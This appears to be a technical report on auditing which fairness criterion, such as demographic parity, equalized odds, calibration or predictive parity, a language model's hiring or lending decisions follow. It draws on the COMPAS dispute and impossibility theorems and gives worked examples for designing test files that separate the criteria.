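# Auditing which fairness criterion a language model implicitly applies

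## The fairness criteria and why they conflict

A fairness criterion is a condition on how a decision procedure treats different groups of people. One requires the procedure to select the same share of each group, another requires it to make mistakes about each group equally often, and there are many more. When groups differ in how often they have the predicted outcome, these criteria generally cannot all hold at once. A language model that screens job applicants or rates borrowers will then satisfy some criteria and violate others, usually without anyone having chosen which. An audit aims to identify which criterion, if any, the model's decisions follow.

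Suppose an employer gives a language model 2,000 applications, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the prompt asks only for a fair shortlist. In group A 500 applicants are qualified, and in group B 250 are. The model could shortlist equal numbers from both groups, give qualified people the same chance whichever group they come from, or rank everyone by how likely they are to be qualified and apply a single cutoff. Each policy has serious defenders. The shortlists differ because the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome in question, is 50 per cent in group A and 25 per cent in group B.

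An evaluator gets a decision from a language model by reading the answer it writes, such as "shortlist" or "reject". To get a probability, the evaluator either asks the model to state a number or compares the probabilities it computes for "yes" and "no" as the next word or word fragment.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between fairness criteria to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and then showed that they could not all be satisfied at once.

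### The criteria and their defenders

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person has the outcome (for example, is qualified or repays the loan), D = 1 means the model selects the person, and S is a score between 0 and 1.

**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | group A) = P(D = 1 | group B)

Statistical parity applies most naturally in employment law. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection rate for a protected group below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces a ratio now common in fairness research to that rule. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Auditors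 can also compute it without knowing who was really qualified, whereas equalized odds, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out, depends on reliable ground truth that they often lack.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to demographic parity. First, a decision-maker can satisfy it by selecting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, in equal percentages, and this can happen by accident when there is little data on one of the groups. Second, when base rates differ between the groups, the criterion rules out the perfect predictor, which selects exactly the people who have the outcome.

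Their alternative is **equal opportunity**, which requires equal true positive rates (TPR), the share selected among people who have the outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

**Equalized odds** adds the same condition for people with Y = 0, so that false positive rates (FPR) match as well. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. Hardt and his co-authors also liked the incentive it creates. If a lender predicts badly for one group, the lender bears the cost and can reduce it by gathering better data. There is also a moral case for the criterion. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observe in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that when people who will not reoffend get higher risk scores in one group than in the other, those with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant them.

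**Calibration within groups** applies to scores. In every group, people with a score of r have the outcome a fraction r of the time:

P(Y = 1 | S = r, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = r, group B) = r

A score can be calibrated for a whole population but badly miscalibrated for groups within it. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) imagine 100 released prisoners with a score of 0.8, of whom 80 reoffend. The score is calibrated for the 100 as a whole, but 81 of them are men, 80 of whom reoffend, and none of the other 19 do. A judge who knew this would have good reason to interpret the score differently by sex. Kleinberg and his co-authors' main argument for calibration within groups is that, without it, decision-makers have an incentive to treat people with identical scores differently.

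Some defenders of calibration also defend the **single-threshold rule**, which selects everyone whose estimated chance of the outcome exceeds one cut-off, whatever their group. According to the reasoning Loi and Heitz report, if scores are calibrated and every future reoffender would do equal harm, only a single cut-off holds everyone to the same expected harm.

**Predictive parity** is the counterpart of calibration for yes-or-no decisions. It requires that the same share of the selected have the outcome in each group:

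P(Y = 1 | D = 1, group A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, group B)

Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who have the outcome, to be equal across groups. It is easily confused with calibration, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off. If most selected people in one group score just above the cut-off and most in the other score far above it, those selected from the second group will have the outcome more often, even though every score is accurate.

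Moral argument has not shown which of the five criteria is best. Loi and Heitz apply one philosophical account of wrongful discrimination to two cases. In the first, a recommendation system's miscalibrated scores make one group worse off and so discriminate against it. In the second, the scores are also miscalibrated but make nobody worse off, so they do not discriminate. Loi and Heitz also endorse a thought experiment from earlier work against the view that fairness always requires equal error rates.

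### The conflict in yes-or-no decisions

The clash between predictive parity and equalized odds is a matter of counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have the outcome, and the model selects TPR × pN of those. The remaining (1 − p)N do not have it, and the model selects FPR × (1 − p)N of those. Dividing the wrongly selected by the rightly selected gives

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

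and solving for the false positive rate gives the identity at the centre of Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This holds for any procedure that selects at least one person with the outcome, whether a regression, a language model or a magistrate. If both groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the second and third factors are equal across groups. The first factor still differs, so the false positive rates must differ too.

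In the hiring example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and one third for group B. If 80 per cent of the shortlisted are qualified in both groups, and 60 per cent of the qualified are shortlisted in both, then the false positive rate is 15 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B. Any model that keeps those two percentages equal across the groups will have a false positive rate three times as high in group A as in group B.

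An imperfect model can avoid this conflict in one way, by never selecting an unqualified person. Its PPV is then 1 and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and it can still miss many qualified people, provided it misses them at the same rate in each group. Equal opportunity alone, which has no condition on false positives, does not conflict with predictive parity.

### The theorem for scores

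Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for probability scores, using two balance conditions in place of equal error rates. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. A score can satisfy both conditions and calibration within groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. If scores are calibrated, then adding up all the scores in a group gives the number of people in the group who have the outcome, so the average score over the whole group is the base rate p. Hence

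(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates p differ, both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations become one, which has many solutions, including the useless one in which everybody's score is the base rate.

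The result holds however the scores are computed, whether by human judges or software. Even if the three conditions hold only to within a small error, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. Editing the data to make base rates equal is a doubtful remedy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues, also from 2026, in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10 per cent when they used audit-study data.

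Scores can satisfy calibration and one of the two balance conditions. The method in *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) takes the group with better predictions and replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group average. This preserves calibration but makes the group's predictions worse, until the chosen error matches the other group's. The researchers proved that no method starting from the best available scores does better, and they found the result unsettling because the procedure discards information about people chosen at random.

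### Demographic parity against the others

Neither derivation involves demographic parity, so its conflicts with the other criteria need separate arguments, and some of these conflicts are stronger than others. The arguments start from the formula for a group's selection rate, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so the gap between their selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). When base rates differ, demographic parity therefore also holds only if TPR equals FPR, which means qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones, as in a lottery. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the equivalent result for scores, that a score meeting both criteria carries no information about the outcome.

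Demographic parity conflicts even more strongly with calibration. A group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have equal average scores, even with perfect prediction. Decisions are less constrained than scores. An employer can keep the scores calibrated and still equalize selection rates by using a separate cut-off for each group, though this gives up the single-threshold rule.

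Equal opportunity alone is compatible with demographic parity, but the false positive rates will then be unequal. Suppose the model shortlists 300 people from each group of 1,000 and finds half of the qualified people in each. Group A's shortlist then has 250 qualified and 50 unqualified people, and group B's has 125 and 175. The false positive rates are 10 per cent and about 23 per cent. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where somebody might want both criteria. A high school offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing, and administrators want to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils and to miss pupils in need at the same rate in both groups. A perfect predictor would not select equal numbers, because it selects each group at its base rate.

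Predictive parity can coexist with equal selection rates too. Suppose the model shortlists 200 applicants from each group, and 160 in each group are qualified. Both criteria hold, but a qualified applicant's chance of being shortlisted is 32 per cent in group A and 64 per cent in group B, so equal opportunity cannot also hold. Predictive parity and equal selection rates do conflict if parity must extend to rejected applicants, because of the 800 people rejected in each group, 340 are qualified in group A and only 90 in group B.

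Compatible pairs of fairness criteria are harder to audit. If a model satisfies both criteria, an auditor can't tell from that alone which one it applies, or whether it applies either, because a model can satisfy a criterion without applying it.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results became famous because of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial product sold by Northpointe. Courts in the United States use it to give criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. To compare errors, it used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, counted a new arrest as reoffending, and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

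A "positive" here is unfavorable to the defendant. It means that COMPAS rated the defendant higher risk, so a false positive is a person who was rated higher risk but had no new arrest. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give the following rates.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
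| Rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have been labeled low-risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates, and that by the correct statistics the scales are equally accurate for both groups. The last row of the table gives the kind of figure Northpointe meant.

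Both sides' figures were broadly correct. Chouldechova reanalysed the same data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity at the cut-offs that mattered. She also found unequal error rates across the range of cut-offs, including the stricter one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. The two sides were applying different criteria, and with base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, no imperfect tool of this kind could have satisfied both.

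The theorem makes some imbalance unavoidable, but it does not justify the particular error rates COMPAS had. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the base rates in the table would make the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who went on to be arrested (72 per cent, against 52 per cent for white defendants). A different tool could have put the imbalance in another measure or divided it differently among them.

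The data also have weaknesses. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important problem in how ProPublica built its two-year samples. The data also use new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily, that distorts the measured base rates and every criterion in the table except the comparison of selection rates.

### How far the theorems reach

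The theorems concern exact equality, or equality to within a very small error, which few people who run such systems insist on. Bell and colleagues studied the effect of allowing gaps of a few percentage points, using both analysis and experiments on five real datasets. They found that many models can then nearly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values together, even when base rates differ moderately.

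Chouldechova's identity makes this less surprising. With base rates of 50 and 40 per cent, a PPV of 80 per cent and a TPR of 50 per cent in both groups, the false positive rates are 12.5 and 8.3 per cent, a gap of about four points. Selecting fewer people lowers both rates and narrows the gap, which fits another of their findings, that a tighter limit on places can make more models feasible. But close base rates make an audit harder, because rival criteria then predict nearly the same decisions. An auditor can tell the criteria apart only when the base rates differ widely.

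Another approach treats the score and the decision as separate outputs. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require the score to be calibrated and the decision, made by applying the same cut-off to everyone's score, to have equal error rates across groups. Their construction starts from a yes-or-no decision that already has equal error rates. It then gives each person a score equal to the actual frequency of the outcome among people in the same group who received the same decision. These scores are calibrated by design and take only two values per group. If the higher value is above the decision-maker's cut-off in both groups and the lower value is below it, applying that cut-off reproduces the equal-error decisions.

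Calibrated scores can produce decisions with equal error rates only when the available information predicts the outcome well enough. Even then, predictive values stay unequal, and the decisions are generally not the most accurate possible. When Reich and Vijaykumar applied a refined version of this method to COMPAS, it removed the disparity in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Calibrated probabilities from a language model are therefore weak evidence about the error rates of its decisions, and an evaluator has to test both calibration and error rates.

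All of these results take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets them change as people respond to the classifier. The difference matters for policy over time, but much less for an audit on a fixed set of files, where the evaluator knows or sets the base rates.

The 2026 theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola, by contrast, establishes a broader impossibility. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups; for demographic parity, the quantity is 1 if the model selects a person and 0 if it does not. The theorem represents the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector, and each criterion measures that vector along one direction. If a model passes every test on a finite list, the vector is at right angles to all the directions on the list. Unless the vector is zero, its own direction gives another criterion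 that the model violates. So no finite checklist can certify a model as fair, and unlike the older theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

Passing several fairness criteria never establishes that a model is "fair", but an evaluator can still ask which criterion its decisions fit. The standard for "fair" here is severe because it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would object to. In practice, the potential unfairness left after meeting some criteria can be tiny. On the COMPAS data, what was left after the two best criteria was too small to measure, though those two were directions derived mathematically, not any of the five criteria that people argue about.

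## What it means for a model to apply a criterion

An evaluator who reports that a language model "applies demographic parity" might be making any of four claims:

- The model's decisions on some set of files satisfy demographic parity.
- The model follows a rule that would go on satisfying demographic parity if the applicants changed.
- The model, when asked how it decides, answers that it selects equal shares of each group.
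- Something inside the model represents the equal-shares rule and drives the decisions.

The decisions can satisfy the criterion while the other three claims are all false. Suppose a model shortlists everyone with at least five years' experience, and 300 of the 1,000 applicants in each group have that much. The selection rate is 30 per cent in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Next month each group again has 1,000 applicants, but 400 in group A and 200 in group B have enough experience, so the same model shortlists 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Parity held in the first month only because the two groups had equal numbers of experienced applicants. The model's stated method is to pick the strongest candidates and ignore their background. A researcher who examined its internal workings would find something that tracks years of experience and nothing that tracks the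 share selected from each group.

To say that a model "applies" a criterion is to claim that its decisions would still fit the criterion if the applicants were different. An employer usually needs to know this, because next month's applicants will be different people. A model's description of its own method is separate evidence, since the description may not match how the model decides. A claim about the model's internals must establish both that the model carries information about groups and that this information affects its decisions, because a model can carry such information without using it.

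Poor information can produce equal error rates even when no one aimed for them. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) used the Broward County data to imagine a court that detains everyone with at least a 25 per cent estimated risk of violent reoffending. Black defendants again had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants. They then blurred the black defendants' scores by averaging, much as Pleiss and colleagues did. The gap closed when those scores were barely better than random, with a randomly chosen reoffender outscoring a randomly chosen non-reoffender 57 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent. A tool built on little information about black defendants could have produced the same equal false positive rates.

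More outcome statistics would not show which criterion a model applies. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical worlds. In one, an insurer sees each applicant's driving record, which is related to group membership only through the outcome, and a score based on the record alone has equal error rates across groups. In the other, a lender sees each applicant's wealth, which differs by group and directly determines the chance of repayment, and the lender's score has equal error rates only after a correction for group membership. Group, outcome and score have the same joint statistics in both worlds, even though the insurer ignores group membership and the lender adjusts for it. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) extends the point to data that include applicants' features, using two cases that look identical in the data although group causally influences the decision in only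 one. An auditor who has only a loan officer's past decisions therefore needs causal assumptions to tell such cases apart, whereas an auditor of a language model can edit an applicant's file and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

Some changes of population are poor tests, because almost any model would pass them. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) includes a proof that a model with equal error rates keeps them when only the groups' shares of the population change. Each error rate is calculated within one group, so the group's size doesn't affect it. Adding more qualified applicants of the same kind doesn't change the error rates either, if the model assesses each file separately. A model that shortlists 60 per cent of qualified applicants will still shortlist 60 per cent when there are more of them, though the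 group's selection rate will rise. To test for an equal-error rule, the evaluator has to change what qualified people's files look like, for example by giving those in group B less formal experience. The change also has to be large. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives upper limits on how far a predictor's violations of demographic parity or equalized odds can grow when the population shifts by a bounded amount, so a model may remain fair after a small shift even if it doesn't apply the rule.

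### The candidate rules

An audit needs a list of rules that the decisions might fit. Seven cover most of what an evaluator is likely to meet.

| Rule | How it treats applicants | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Selects anyone whose estimated chance of the outcome exceeds one cut-off | The cut-off |
| Cut-offs that equalize selection | Sets a cut-off for each group so that equal shares pass | Selection rates |
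| Cut-offs that equalize error rates | Sets a cut-off for each group so that true positive rates, false positive rates or both match | Error rates |
| Formal equality | Gives the same decision to two files that differ only in group | The decision on matched files |
| Context-dependent treatment | Uses group membership where the task warrants it and ignores it elsewhere | The reason for using group membership |
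| Flat preference | Lowers the bar for one group by a set amount, whatever the applicants are like | The size of the advantage |
| No stable rule | Varies with wording, order or chance | Nothing |

The single-threshold rule and formal equality can require different decisions, although they sound alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who call formal equality "anti-classification", found that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. If a woman and a man have otherwise identical files, formal equality requires the same decision for both, but a single cut-off on actual risk may release the woman and detain the man.

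If a model underrates group B and applies one cut-off to its own estimates, it will appear to have set a higher bar for group B. A single cut-off can also make unfair decisions look fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges risk by postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. If black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated and one cut-off applies to everybody, yet the bank turns away creditworthy black applicants who live in areas with high default rates. This resembles redlining, which is illegal in the United States. An evaluator testing for a single cut-off therefore has to collect the model's probability estimates as well as its decisions, and check how much of the information in each file the estimates use.

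Rules that set a separate cut-off for each group can be very hard to tell apart. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) describe such a rule as selecting a member of group g whenever the estimated chance of the outcome is at least t_g, and they define discrimination as using different values of t for different groups. On the Broward data, where the best single cut-off for detention was 25 per cent, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the best cut-offs for equalizing false positive rates were 17 per cent for black defendants and 31 per cent for white defendants. For demographic parity, they were 16 and 31 per cent. An evaluator who recovered cut-offs like these from a model's decisions could hardly tell which of the two criteria the model was applying.

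Using different cut-offs for two groups does not show that a model is equalizing anything. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) describes an employer who sets a test marked out of 100 and hires anyone who reaches the threshold for their group. If men need 60 and women need 65, the employer may be balancing some rate or may just prefer men. Changing the applicants distinguishes the two explanations. An employer who recalculates the thresholds to equalize selection rates will set equal thresholds when the groups have the same score distribution, and will swap the thresholds when the groups swap distributions. An employer with a fixed preference for men will keep the five-point gap in both cases.

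A model that treats people differently depending on context can seem to follow no rule if an evaluator pools results from different tasks. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that one may want to keep gender out of lending decisions, while pregnancy status can be essential to a medical decision. A model that used sex in a clinic and ignored it in a bank would be following a consistent principle. An evaluator can fairly conclude that a model has no stable rule only if its decisions still vary within one task and nothing in the task explains the variation.

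### Why error rates do not reveal the rule

Which rates are equal across groups depends on the applicants as well as on the model's rule, so comparing rates may not reveal the rule. In the following example, two groups have the same base rate, and a model with accurate estimates shortlists everyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 applicants with stronger files | 90% likely to be qualified | 60% likely to be qualified |
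| 500 applicants with weaker files | 10% likely to be qualified | 40% likely to be qualified |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

The model used one cut-off for everybody and shortlisted the same share of each group. Compared with group A, qualified applicants from group B still had a much worse chance of being shortlisted, and unqualified applicants had a much better one. This happened because the model's estimates were more spread out for group A, whose files distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants much better than group B's do. To give qualified applicants from group B the same 90 per cent chance as those from group A, the model would also have to shortlist three quarters of the weaker files in group B, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 85 per cent.

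Corbett-Davies and Goel explain the general pattern using the risk distribution, their term for the spread of true probabilities within a group. Its average is the base rate, and its width depends on how well the available information predicts the outcome. The treatment of people at the margin, close to the cut-off, reveals the decision rule. Error rates also average over people far from the cut-off, so they change with the shape of the distribution even when the rule stays the same. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

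It also affects the success rate of those selected. In an example by Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to anyone at least 50 per cent likely to repay, and 71 per cent of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64 per cent in the other. Someone comparing only those two figures would wrongly conclude that the bank had held the first group to a stricter standard. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of bias on LinkedIn, makes the same argument about hiring and adds that auditors often cannot see the distribution of true qualifications. An evaluator who writes the test files can avoid this problem by setting the distribution in advance.

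Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that error rates are poor measures of fairness. They reject Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives to gather better data, because error rates can differ even when the information is equally good for both groups. On the Broward data, their predictions ranked black defendants about as accurately as white ones (76 and 75 per cent on the measure used above), but the false positive rates still differed widely. An auditor does not have to settle that dispute, but does need to know that a single cut-off can produce unequal error rates and that many rules can produce equal ones.

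### One file at a time or the whole pool

Many screening systems would send a language model one application per prompt. The model then has no access to the selection rate, which depends on all the applications together, or to true and false positive rates, which also depend on outcomes that nobody knows yet. It therefore cannot monitor a group rate and correct it. It can still fully follow the single-threshold rule or formal equality, because both concern how individual applications are treated.

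A model can use cut-offs that a person or a training process fitted earlier, as in the method of Hardt and colleagues. Choosing the cut-offs requires statistics on scores, groups and outcomes for a whole population, but applying them requires only one person's score and group. Two fixed cut-offs are enough for equal opportunity. Equalized odds may need more, with a lower and an upper cut-off for a group and a random decision for anyone who scores between them. A model that gives inconsistent answers on identical files near the cut-off may therefore still be applying a rule, although chance variation is the simpler explanation.

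Cut-offs fitted to one population stay the same when the population changes. Suppose a model requires a 60 per cent chance of being qualified from group A and 40 per cent from group B, and that this once gave equal selection rates. If the two groups later become identical, the model will select more people from group B. On the new files it then behaves as if it had a flat preference for group B, however the cut-offs arose. An evaluator can vary the groups' base rates stated in the prompt and see whether the cut-offs move. If they don't, the model is not adjusting to keep a rate equal across groups, even if that rate was equal on the original files.

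Choosing the best ten of 40 applications in a single prompt is a different task from judging each application alone. The model can count how many people it has chosen from each group, and its decision about one applicant can depend on who else applied. An agent that works through the files in sequence and keeps notes could also keep a tally and lower its standard for a group that was falling behind in selections, so the order of the files would matter. Results from single files are therefore weak evidence about decisions over a whole pool, and an audit should use the format that the employer will use.

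### Why training leaves the criterion open

Developers could train a model on examples of fair decisions, but the examples may not determine which criterion it learns. Suppose the examples come from two groups that each have a base rate of 40 per cent and equally informative files. One cut-off might select 30 per cent of each group, including 60 per cent of the qualified and 10 per cent of the unqualified. Those decisions satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, and they also fit formal equality and the single-threshold rule. A model could learn any of these rules and reproduce every example. The rules lead to different decisions only when groups differ in their base rates or in how informative their files are, and the examples include no such groups.

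The rule the model follows then depends on something else, which may be trivial. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equally good scores on ordinary held-out data behaved differently on stress tests. The differences came from arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the random starting point of training. The researchers found signs of this problem in every application they examined, with fairness among the things affected. Those models are older than today's language models, so the study is evidence for the mechanism but doesn't show how large its effect is now.

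Fairness training for language models may not supply the missing information. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that labels bias in individual steps of a model's written reasoning, trains a second model to score new steps, and gives more weight to answers whose reasoning scores well. These labels can penalize a step that assumes women will leave the job early. They don't show whether the shortlist should have equal selection rates or equal true positive rates, because neither is a property of a reasoning step. The people who write the labels may not agree on which rates should be equal. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024), a survey, notes a lack of clear agreement on which definition to use for language models in each context.

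### Whether there is a single rule to find

A general-purpose model may lack the fairness criterion that an audit assumes it has. Anthis and colleagues argue that group criteria need a target population, such as the defendants in one county, and that a language model has none, because its training text is not a database of people with recorded characteristics and its users will apply it to many populations, tasks and kinds of group. They cite a theorem by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be applied to. They conclude that a generally fair language model is impossible, though they acknowledge they did not develop their argument mathematically.

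The argument is a strong objection to certifying that a model is fair in general, or that it applies equalized odds in every setting, but a much weaker objection to auditing one use. A company that screens warehouse applicants with a fixed prompt, for example, has supplied the task, groups and population that the model alone lacks. Anthis and colleagues also recommend evaluation in specific contexts. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They decline to prescribe outcomes, such as meeting the four-fifths rule, for a model whose uses are unknown. They ask the companies that deploy the model to evaluate it in their own setting, and the companies that supply it to study how development choices affect fairness.

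An audit can report that, for a particular job and prompt, a model's shortlisting decisions fit a single threshold when it is given one file at a time and equal selection rates when it is given the whole pool. It can also report where the behaviour changes, including changes that come from [the framing of the question](#) alone, or that none of the rules tested predicts the decisions better than chance. These findings apply only to the step the evaluator tested. Anthis and colleagues note that fairness guarantees for two models do not guarantee fairness in a system that combines them. Similarly, a recruiter who interviews only the top half of the model's shortlist adds a cut-off that the audit did not test.

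## Building test cases that separate the criteria

An evaluator who writes the applications, instead of collecting them, can choose cases on which the candidate criteria disagree, which can greatly reduce the testing an audit needs. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the criterion that best matched ordinary people's judgements. Each test showed ten hypothetical people, their true outcomes and the predictions of two algorithms, and the participant picked the more discriminatory algorithm. In simulations where participants followed a known criterion with some noise, identifying the criterion took at least 600 tests in random order, but only about 20 when a program picked each test to distinguish between the criteria that were still plausible.

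In the same experiment, demographic parity matched 80 per cent of real participants when the predictions concerned crime and 73 per cent when they concerned skin cancer. When Srivastava and colleagues dropped it from the list of candidates and added other criteria, they could not confidently match most participants to any criterion on the list. So if a model fits none of the candidates, the evaluator should suspect that the list is incomplete before concluding that the model has no rule.

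### The steps in order

1. Choose one decision and two groups, and define the outcome. "Qualified" could mean performing well after six months in the job.
2. Fix the true outcomes. Write files that imply a certain chance of being qualified, and assign outcomes at that frequency, so that six of every ten files written to look 60 per cent likely belong to qualified people.
3. Make the base rates differ widely between the groups.
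4. Write down what each candidate rule predicts for every figure the audit will compute.
5. Set the number of files by the smallest difference between predictions that the audit has to detect.
6. Run the model in the format the employer will use, and only then compare its decisions with the predictions.

In the second step, the model cannot infer what chance the evaluator had in mind, so the prompt can supply it, for example by stating that six in ten past applicants with this test result did the job well. The files must also leave real doubt about who is qualified. If they made this clear, a model could classify every applicant correctly and so satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, and the test could not distinguish the two criteria.

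The files should be equally informative about both groups. Otherwise, a gap in error rates might arise because one group's files contain less information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulation that an evaluator could copy, with 20,000 people in two equal groups and base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. A hidden signal distinguishes people with the outcome from people without it equally well in both groups. Each person's score combines that signal with the group's base rate, so the scores are calibrated by construction.

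### A worked example

The following example was invented for this report. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified in Group A and 30 in Group B. The table shows one possible shortlist under each of three criteria.

| Criterion | Group | Qualified + unqualified selected | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
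| Equalized odds | A | 48 + 8 | 56% | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| | B | 24 + 14 | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Demographic parity | A | 45 + 5 | 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 90% |
| | B | 27 + 23 | 50% | 90% | 33% | 54% |
| Predictive parity | A | 48 + 12 | 60% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| | B | 20 + 5 | 25% | 67% | 7% | 80% |

The false positive rate alone distinguishes all three criteria. It is equal across groups under equalized odds, 20 points higher in group B under demographic parity, and 23 points higher in group A under predictive parity. The true positive rate shows the same pattern with smaller gaps. Selection rates are less useful because, although they identify demographic parity, group A is selected more often under both of the other criteria, by 18 and 35 points, and the size of those gaps also depends on how selective the model is.

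Many other shortlists would satisfy each criterion. A stricter model could satisfy equalized odds by choosing 30 qualified and 4 unqualified people from group A, and 15 qualified and 7 unqualified people from group B. The evaluator should therefore write down how the groups' rates must relate under each criterion, rather than specific counts. Under predictive parity, for example, the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate must be 3.5 times as high in group A as in group B, however many people the model selects. This follows from Chouldechova's identity because p/(1 − p) is 1.5 in group A and 0.43 in group B.

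A model that selects people at random satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, even when base rates differ between groups. So before comparing groups, an evaluator should check that the model selects qualified people more often than unqualified ones.

### Why equal base rates spoil the test

If a model is tested on two groups with the same share of qualified people, the results may fit several rules at once, like the training examples described earlier. For example, if 50 of the 100 applicants in each group are qualified, a model with a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent in both groups selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from each. The selection rate is then 50 per cent and the predictive value 80 per cent in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity as well as equalized odds.

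When base rates are equal across groups, a model with equal true and false positive rates also satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity, because a group's selection rate and predictive value depend only on its base rate and those two rates. The evaluator therefore can't tell which criterion the model applies. Violations can still be informative. For example, if the groups are the same size, a model that selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified candidates from group A, but 35 and 15 from group B, satisfies demographic parity and fails equalized odds and predictive parity.

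The gap between selection rates under equalized odds shows how much power a test has. It equals the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which in the worked example is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The gap is zero when the base rates are equal or the files carry no information.

Very informative files make equalized odds harder to distinguish from predictive parity. If the true and false positive rates in the example were 95 and 5 per cent in both groups, the groups' predictive values under equalized odds would be 97 and 89 per cent. The gap between them would shrink from 23 points to under eight.

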